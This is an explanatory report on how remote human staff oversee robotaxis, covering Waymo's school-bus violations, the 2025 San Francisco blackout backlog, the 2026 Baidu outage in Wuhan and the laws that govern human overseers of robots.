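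The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets during school bus hours, but the company "respectfully declined", the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, according to a news article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported 24 violations in total by mid-January.

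In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened mainly during the winter. It is unclear how many of those incidents involved a wrong answer from an assistant. NHTSA had asked about this in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including what criteria an assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

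Waymo has had a similar problem with police officers. At the end of November 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they did not always stay stopped for an officer's hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). As with the buses, the cars had to detect when they could leave as well as when to stop.

Waymo and its critics disagree about whether human drivers do better than its cars around school buses. After the November 2025 update, Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than people, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He also thinks a person with dozens of such violations would have lost their licence, though a whole fleet meets far more school buses than any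 one driver.

A fair comparison would use violations per encounter, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered. The number of violations is also uncertain, because cities other than Austin have probably missed some. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, whereas Atlanta, where schools reported six violations, depends on witnesses.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

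On 3 February 2026, three weeks after the Austin incident, Senator Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies. Most refused to reveal how often their assistants intervene or to list crashes and near misses in which remote advice played a part. Motional said it had had none. The companies were more open about delays and staffing, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey and the companies' letters show.

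| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | Where the assistants work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | US |
| May Mobility | 100–140; worst case 500 | Michigan | US |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | US |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | US |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Philippine for staff there |
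| Zoox | Worst case 333 | United States | US |

Markey found that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and that no other company in the survey uses staff abroad. The companies do not dispute these findings.

His office also drew inferences from the Austin case, some of them weak. It asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. But the assistant was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff without US licences are overseas. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely cause, since the stop arms were out both before the question and after the answer. The office argued more convincingly that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

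The same caution applies to overseas staff in general. School bus rules vary between countries, so passing an American driving test may well help, although Waymo says it teaches its Philippine staff the local American rules. Nobody has published error rates for the different centres. The delay is 100 milliseconds longer from overseas, which would matter if staff were steering the car but is a small part of an exchange that takes seconds.

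Fatigue may affect the assistants' answers more than the connection does, and the companies' work schedules differ widely. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility's assistants work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

Waymo argues that the public would learn little from the number of requests, because its cars resolve most of them without help and make fewer per mile than they used to. Waymo is right that the number alone would not be enough, since outsiders would also need to know how many answers the cars acted on and how many of those were wrong. Waymo treats these details as trade secrets, saying competitors could learn from them. Markey's office has said he will propose a law on remote staff.

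### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to tell Markey that it lets staff drive its cars remotely. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take over only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

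In May 2026 a Tesla Model Y stopped in a residential dead end in Houston and needed help to get out. It ended up on a grassy slope, and Tesla's remote operator hit a tree stump at about 2 mph while trying to free it. Nobody was injured. These details come from 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告* (2026), a Chinese financial site's machine-written summary of Tesla's report to NHTSA. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, confirms that the report formally classes the crash as a remote-operator collision.

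It was the first of Tesla's 22 robotaxi crash reports to list a remote driver. But details that Tesla withheld until May showed that two earlier crashes had also involved one, making at least three of 22, or about one in seven. By late November, a remote operator had intervened in five of the reported crashes, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company.

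Tesla's fleet was small for much of this time. It had 59 cars in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), and about 1,000 by October, according to an estimate in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Several crashes in so small a fleet are worrying, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate the risk per takeover without knowing how often operators take over. Operators also get the hardest cases, since a car needs rescuing only when it is already stuck in a difficult spot.

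A remote driver controls the car directly, so Tesla relies on low speed to limit the damage from a mistake. A remote assistant only advises the car's software, which can still brake for an obstacle if the advice is wrong. But no 10 mph limit applies to a car that is following advice, so one wrong answer can lead it to pass a school bus at normal speed.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's broader defence is that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. In November 2026 Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo (2024) had earlier reported 72 percent fewer over its first 25 million miles.

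Waymo makes such comparisons by measuring its cars' crash rate per mile against a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. It does this separately for different kinds of crash, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. The benchmark has to be an estimate, because people do not report every minor crash and do not drive exactly the same streets at the same times as robotaxis. Moderate errors in the benchmark would not remove an 82 percent difference, but the analysis is Waymo's own.

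Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. By that standard, the injury figures are good evidence for Waymo, because they include the effects of everything the assistants did, including their mistakes.

These figures are much weaker evidence about school buses. None of the Austin violations caused a collision, so none counts against Waymo in this comparison. The figures also combine many versions of the software, and the fault behind the recall appeared with a single release. Cars rarely encounter stopped school buses, so Waymo's cars could handle them worse than human drivers do without visibly affecting the average.

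## Fleets that stopped together in San Francisco, 2025, and Wuhan, 2026

The Waymo car in Austin requested help and got a wrong answer. About three weeks earlier, on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars in San Francisco had waited at traffic lights that were out because too many cars were requesting help at once and the answers came late. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, and some passengers struggled to reach anyone who could help.

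### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and some traffic lights were dark by noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, then waits until someone replies.

Waymo wrote three days later, in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But their requests for confirmation came in "a concentrated spike", and the resulting backlog left some cars standing in already jammed streets.

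Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself.

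In the remaining cases, someone had to retrieve the car in person. SFCTA, the city's transportation planning agency, counted at least 63 such retrievals in its summary of a March public hearing. SFCTA also wrote there that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars, since the 829 cars stopped nearly twice each on average.

Waymo argues, probably rightly, that 1,593 overstates its effect on traffic, because the total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion. But the 96 percent figure may understate the harm, since a car that blocked a junction for 50 minutes and then drove away counts as having continued by itself. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in early January the company had refused to give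 regulators even the number of stalled cars, calling it a trade secret. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, on behalf of the agency and the police, fire and emergency management departments. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, people reported 42 incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

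The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars hindered its crews. At 5.14 p.m. dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which met a stationary Waymo car on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5.28 and again at 5.55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked Grant Avenue as firefighters headed to a burning building. The city had twice messaged self-driving car companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher phoned Waymo about the blocked street at 5.43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

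In the third case, firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car so that the crews behind them could get through. This was more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot have caused every obstruction.

The city cautions that 42 is probably an undercount, because its staff keep records to run emergency services rather than to study robotaxis, and many were too busy that night to write anything down. The blackout would have caused gridlock even without robotaxis. Calls to 911 were about 40 percent above average, and the large majority were unrelated to self-driving cars.

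### How the confirmation checks overloaded the staff

Asking a person is sensible when a single car reaches a dark traffic signal, because a mistake could cause a crash and waiting a few seconds for confirmation does almost no harm. Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars, and found that they worked in smaller outages.

The assistants' workload roughly doubles if either the number of cars on the road or the number of dark traffic signals each car meets doubles. In December 2025, Waymo had a large fleet in San Francisco when nearly a third of the city's streets lost power. Each car sent its own request, even when another car had just sent the same one about the same junction.

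Waymo's cars usually resolve most of their own requests before anyone answers, but cars at dark traffic signals had to wait for confirmation, so their requests stayed in the queue. The waiting cars then held up other traffic, including other Waymo cars.

The overload also made it harder for emergency responders to reach Waymo about stalled cars. City dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed the hotline as well as the assistants.

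Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the roads, and the company did so, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Direct contact between a mayor and the company is a useful last resort, but a city cannot base an emergency plan on it.

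In Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests another way the delays could have grown.

Smith, who had no inside knowledge of Waymo, speculated that companies in the wider industry may sort and assign requests badly once there are more than staff can handle. He thought a poor system could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also saw in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering these cars in the order they called could waste time, because a blocked car cannot act on its answer until the one in front has moved.

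### A worked example of the queue

This example uses the February 2026 staffing of Waymo, about 70 agents for 3,000 cars. Every other figure in this example is an assumption.

Suppose a request takes an agent 30 seconds and each car drives for 30 minutes between requests. Each car then spends half a minute of every 30.5 minutes with an agent. At any moment, about 49 of the 3,000 cars (3,000 × 0.5 ÷ 30.5) are with an agent, so about 49 of the 70 agents, or 70 percent, are busy. Cummings's missile experiment suggested that performance suffers above about that level.

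Seventy agents who each handle two requests a minute can answer 140 a minute. For a fleet of 3,000 cars, they reach capacity when each car sends a request about every 21 minutes.

If the cars need help more often than that, a queue forms. All the agents are now busy, so the average cycle for a car is fixed at 3,000 ÷ 2.333, or 1,286 seconds. Whatever part of the cycle the car does not spend driving, it spends standing still:

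response time = cars ÷ requests served per second − driving time between requests

With ten minutes (600 seconds) of driving between requests, the average response takes 1,286 − 600 = 686 seconds, or about 11 minutes. Multiplying this by the 2.333 requests served per second gives about 1,600 cars standing still.

| Driving time between requests | Average response time | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
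| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 49 |
| 20 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 200 |
| 15 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 900 |
| 10 minutes | 11.4 minutes | 1,600 |
| 5 minutes | 16.4 minutes | 2,300 |

From the first row to the fourth, driving time falls to a third, but the number of stationary cars rises more than thirtyfold. A company that watched only its average response time in normal weeks would get little warning. Real waits near the saturation point would be somewhat longer than those in the table, because requests tend to bunch together.

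Harder requests can cause the same collapse. If each request took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the agents could answer only 70 a minute. Even if each car still drove for the usual 30 minutes between requests, the average response would take about 13 minutes, and 900 cars would be standing still.

The real blackout hit one city, so most of Waymo's fleet was driving normally elsewhere. Suppose the 829 cars in San Francisco needed help after every five minutes of driving, while the other 2,171 still drove for 30 minutes between requests. If all of them shared one queue, the average response would take about five and a half minutes. About 430 cars would be stopped in San Francisco and about 340 in other cities, where the traffic lights were working. Separate queues for each city would protect the other cities but leave San Francisco with fewer agents.

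### The Wuhan outage

Police in Wuhan started receiving reports at 8.57 p.m. that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went to the cars. The police reported no injuries, though videos online showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

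Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. The officer said the doors would open, but some passengers called the police because they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road, was one of those who stayed inside. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

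Another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system cut off each call, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. That passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone picked up. A passenger in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) waited ten minutes for staff who, according to the car's screen, would arrive in five. He then pressed the button and got through within seconds. The employee who answered blamed a network fault, offered a refund and told him he could leave, which he did.

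Staff could therefore still talk to some passengers, and at least one car could drive out of the way. It is unclear whether an employee moved Lu's car or its connection had come back.

#### What caused it

Neither the police nor Baidu had published a cause by early September. The police said they suspected a "system failure" and were still investigating. That phrase could refer to the cars' software, Baidu's servers or the network between them. On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the findings, but FintecDaily reported five months later that Baidu had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or how the company had fixed it.

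*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary 凤凰网 published 100 days after the outage, is more definite. It states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, the remote servers that support the fleet, and that this triggered their minimal risk strategy, which was to stop where they were. The commentary gives no source for this. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, but this was an opinion from outside the company.

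The explanation is plausible, because passengers heard about a network problem and many cars stopped together. But the recorded message and the staff may have been repeating a standard explanation. Caixin Global put Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so a failure of the whole platform might have stopped more than 100, unless many were parked at the time or the officer's count was far too low.

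#### The halt to new permits

A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan.

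By late July the authorities were granting permits again, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. One permit went to Momenta, another Chinese company, for tests in Shenzhen, according to Tessier (2026) in *Robotaxis en Chine*. Baidu's cars returned to three outer districts of Wuhan in early August, about four months after the outage.

### Why the failures were different

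A good safety record can conceal the risk of a common-cause failure. If each of 1,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any evening, independently of the others, about one car will stop each evening, and a small rescue crew can deal with it. If instead there is a one in 1,000 chance each evening that a shared fault stops all the cars, the failure rate per car is the same, but the company will go nearly three years on average without a breakdown before all 1,000 cars stop at once.

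These two fleets look the same in figures per car or per mile. In the first fleet, the chance that 100 cars break down on one evening is negligible. When 100 cars stop together, as they did in Wuhan, they almost certainly share a cause.

In San Francisco, the blackout caused many Waymo cars to need help at once, but they could still drive and remote assistants could still reach them. Waymo mainly had too few assistants, and twice as many might have kept most of the cars moving. If a lost connection did stop the cars in Wuhan, extra assistants would have helped little because they couldn't have sent the cars an answer. Baidu would have needed people on the road, or cars that could reach a safe place without help.

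The two problems can also arise together. When a hundred cars stop at once, many anxious passengers call for help at the same time, and Baidu's telephone staff seem to have struggled with the calls. In San Francisco, Waymo had started calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge, because of power cuts at its own facilities. A wider blackout could also have taken down the mobile network, which would have left assistants unable to help.

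In both cities, stopping was a reasonable response for a single car. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, reports the Chinese press's conclusion that one car's safe stop can become a hazard for a whole city when dozens of cars do the same. An engineer who tests the stopping rule on one car will probably approve it without learning what happens when a hundred cars follow it on the same ring road.

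### Preventing the next backlog

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the March hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies", The Voice of San Francisco reported. In the worked example, if cars requested help after every ten minutes of driving, keeping up would take 3,000 × 0.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 143 agents, roughly twice the number on duty.

The extra agents would have to start almost immediately. If every car in the example suddenly needed help three times as often, roughly 660 cars would be standing still after five minutes and about 1,000 after ten, so calling people in from home would be far too slow. Waymo could train employees who do other jobs and have them log in when an alarm sounds. But they would be out of practice and would start when demand was highest, and even the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was doing the job regularly.

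Mahmood also questioned how Waymo could justify relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Distance has an advantage, because a blackout or earthquake in San Francisco would not affect the building where the staff work. But they depend on a long chain of network connections and cannot walk over to a car and move it.

#### Choosing who goes first

Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage system, which ranks problems by urgency. Triage does not let the agents answer more requests, so in the example 1,600 cars would still be stopped. But the car in front of the ambulance would move before one stopped in a quiet side street. This could prevent much of the harm at little cost.

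The agents first have to know which car matters most. On 20 December the city's dispatchers had that information but were on hold, so triage depends on someone answering the hotline. Waymo says it has given its hotline staff more training. Triage also needs to account for cars that block each other. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that robotaxis sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first does not know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". An agent who frees the first car may free the whole line. Applying one answer to every car in the line would be faster still, but a wrong answer would send all of them into the junction.

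#### Asking fewer questions

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which lets the cars cross dark junctions there with fewer checks. The company has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

This could be very effective. In the example, if the cars drove for 20 minutes between requests instead of ten, the number standing still would fall from 1,600 to 200 with no additional staff. Halving the requests helps almost as much as doubling the agents, and it takes effect as soon as someone marks the area.

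The drawback is that the cars make more decisions alone. The change is an improvement only if the software handles dark junctions about as well as an assistant would. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many of them a person confirmed first. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 crossings, a night like 20 December would produce about seven such mistakes, some of which assistants might have caught. A mistake in the shared information could also affect every car in the area, whereas a wrong answer from one assistant normally affects one car.

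This remedy also covers only the problem Waymo knows about. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic around San Francisco's fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with the crowds and traffic even before the fireworks began. Better information about power cuts would not have helped. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches.

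#### Commanding the whole fleet

A single command can reach every connected car without going through the queue. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Still, the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had closed. Suspending rides prevents new trips but does not free cars that are already stuck. Cars returning to a depot may also have to cross more dark junctions and send more queries, which is presumably why the company did not bring them all back at once.

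Someone also has to decide when to give the command. Waymo's staff told the hearing that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and that they had not cancelled trips immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. Both are understandable reasons to wait, but nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. The new alert should shorten that delay only if a manager is willing to strand some passengers on uncertain evidence.

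Stopping a fleet early is easier when the danger is forecast. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during flooding in November 2026. Four days later, San Francisco's mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to pause service in the city before the next storm arrived, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). Parked cars send no requests to the people overseeing them. The drawback is that people lose the service in bad weather, when they may have few other ways to get home, and this would matter more if a city came to depend on robotaxis.

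A car that has lost its link can't receive a fleet-wide command, so it needs a way to leave the traffic lane by itself. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, China's draft national safety standard would require a car to manage with its onboard system when its connection is unstable or remote assistance has failed. This would remove the weakness that supposedly stopped the cars in Wuhan. But pulling over without help can also be dangerous, as it was when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, so the car would have to check that nobody was in the way before it moved.

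#### Rehearsing for an earthquake

San Francisco's officials are mainly worried about larger fleets and larger disasters. In their filing, they mention the fires after the 1906 earthquake and warn that stalled cars could block evacuation routes. The city wants the state to require emergency plans from every robotaxi company, with stricter requirements for larger fleets, and to test the plans in exercises with local agencies.

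The CPUC has so far done less. In May 2026, its staff asked Waymo how it would protect passengers and the public during a major disruption. Waymo described its incident teams and how it communicates with riders, and in August the staff approved its expansion to more of California in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency, citing the December blackout, had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The staff replied that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

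An exercise, unlike a written plan, could show how long extra agents take to start answering and whether the hotline still works when hundreds of cars need help. Waymo could run much of it in simulation by sending its agents several hundred artificial requests on a quiet night.

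## What laws require of the human in control

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, but existing law mostly makes an individual responsible for a robot and lists what that person must know or be able to do. Some of these duties are realistic, but others assume that a person can stay alert for hours or recognise an error that the machine does not signal.

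### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes some AI systems as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's "capacities and limitations", notice malfunctions, override or disregard its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

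The words "in a safe state" matter. The fuel lever at Nogales would have failed this requirement.

Article 14 is weaker on automation bias. It requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias. Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the provision neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that regulators will struggle to enforce a duty to make someone aware of something. A supplier might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. It would be much better to give overseers some wrong recommendations and count how many they accept, but Article 14 doesn't require such a test.

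It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most cases nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can easily check whether two people confirmed the match, but not how carefully they looked.

Article 14 would probably not have applied directly to any of the accidents in the earlier cases, even if they had all happened in the EU. The Act excludes military systems. It leaves cars and drones to existing vehicle and aviation law, and only requires the European Commission to take Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. As passed in 2024, the Act did cover some AI safety components in products such as medical devices and industrial machinery.

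The high-risk duties have also not started. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows weapons that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without anyone approving each shot, so the human judgment may consist of deciding where and when to activate the weapon.

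The directive defines supervised autonomous weapons as those whose operator can intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This standard is sensible, but it sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene, and the time available depends on the weapon and the target. A Patriot crew in 2003 had at most a minute to save a friendly aircraft.

The directive sets more precise requirements for the machine. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Its controls must be readily understandable to trained operators. The military must test it under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

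Weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them. This presumably includes a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The exemption makes sense for a barrage of missiles, but a battery exempted for that reason may spend most of its time under an almost empty sky. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military needs.

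Testing is the directive's strongest safeguard because it can show what operators do with the real equipment. But tests help only if someone acts on the results, and Patriot's developers had not fully acted on theirs before the war in Iraq.

### One pilot, one drone

American rules for small drones, known as Part 107, prohibit anyone from acting as the pilot of "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time". This limit is unusually clear because an inspector can check compliance just by counting the aircraft each pilot is flying.

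The Federal Aviation Administration can waive the limit if an applicant shows that the flight would still be safe, and drone shows depend on these waivers. One approval can raise the maximum from one drone to several hundred. The increase is easier to justify because the pilot of a show does not steer each drone. The waiver's conditions matter more than the number of drones it allows. In Orlando, a requirement for a second person to check the show's position and heading would have been more useful than a limit of 400 drones.

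The standard test for pilots poorly measures their ability to supervise a swarm. Applicants answer 60 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as airspace and weather, and never have to fly a drone. The crews in Melbourne and Orlando, however, needed to know their show software well.

Part 107 also requires the drone to stay in sight unless the FAA waives this rule too. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's view. A presidential order that June had called for a final version within 240 days. The proposal would replace the traditional pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the company's flights overall, and flight coordinators, who monitor the flights and intervene when necessary. A company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 active delivery drones.

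That number limits the company's fleet rather than the workload of any one coordinator. If a storm forces 100 drones to divert, their safety depends on how many coordinators are working and how many drones can land without help. The proposal recognises that software flies these aircraft, and it puts more responsibility on the company, which chooses both the software and the staffing.

### Remote staff in California and Germany

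In 2018 California defined the remote operator of a driverless test car as a licensed person outside the driver's seat who "engages and monitors" the vehicle. The operator must be able to talk to the passengers, and may also be able to drive the car or bring it to a minimal risk condition. "Monitors" could mean watching live video or looking at a dashboard that covers dozens of cars, but only someone watching video could notice a hazard that the car had missed.

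Newer rules are more specific about emergencies. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, it has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Police can also issue notices of traffic violations to the company when there is no driver to ticket. During the San Francisco blackout, before these rules, dispatchers spent far longer than 30 seconds on hold with Waymo. The 30-second rule lets the company decide how to staff the line, and dispatchers can check compliance by timing their calls, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the person who answers can move the car.

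Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor". This person can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but does not have to watch it constantly. The vehicle must provide the information needed to judge each proposal. It must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, and must stop safely instead. The supervisor must then contact the passengers without delay. Supervisors need a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree.

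This is close to a job a person can do. The supervisor responds to a specific proposal, and the car stays put if no approval comes. But, as in Austin, the car may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. An engineering degree may not help the supervisor much in judging whether a school bus is loading, and it does not enable them to answer dozens of cars at once.

| Rule | Time to act | Robots per person | Check on compliance |
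|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No figure | No figure | Assessment by the supplier or an outside body |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Before "unacceptable levels of damage" | No figure | Realistic testing; senior review of some weapons |
| US Part 107 | No figure | One, unless waived | Written test for pilots; FAA review of waivers |
| California | 30 seconds to answer emergency services; two minutes to redirect a fleet | No figure in the 2018 definition | State permits; police notices |
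| Germany | "Without delay" for several duties | No fixed figure | Federal approval of the vehicle; state approval of its area |

None of the civilian rules sets a minimum success rate for the person in control. A company can therefore show that it has trained staff, a working link and a stop command without showing how often its staff give the right answer.

Senator Markey's planned federal legislation on remote staff could fill this gap. Two of his office's main concerns are workers abroad and American driving licences. Rules on these would be easy to enforce but would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin. Congress would probably improve safety more by requiring companies to report how often assistants give wrong answers and how long cars wait when requests surge. It could also require regular unannounced drills, in which companies send their assistants staged scenes and record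 the answers.

### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than not requiring it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions. Some banned fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule the software, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful.

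Green argues from evidence that people are bad at overseeing software. They often accept its wrong recommendations and reject its good ones. If so, a policy that relies on human oversight leaves the software's errors in place. It also makes the software look safe enough to use, since a person is officially in charge. Agencies can then adopt systems they would otherwise have had trouble defending, and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

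He wants institutions to take on much of the burden. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using software for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

Green's argument fits the Tempe crash fairly well. Having an operator behind the wheel made it easier to justify testing an immature system on public roads, and the operator later became, at least in part, what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. However, Green wrote about decisions such as whom to release before trial, where people may disagree even afterwards about the right answer. A robot's mistakes are usually easier to recognise.

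Defenders of human oversight can reply that it fails under bad conditions and that laws can require better ones. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need enough power over the system, access to relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information, while Vasquez had information and power but did not keep watching the road. People do catch errors under better conditions, as the supervisor of the tunnel-exploring robots did.

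An imperfect overseer can also be worth having. An assistant who catches one dangerous mistake in three still prevents some injuries, provided the company does not make the car less cautious because the assistant is there. Green worries that companies and agencies will do that.

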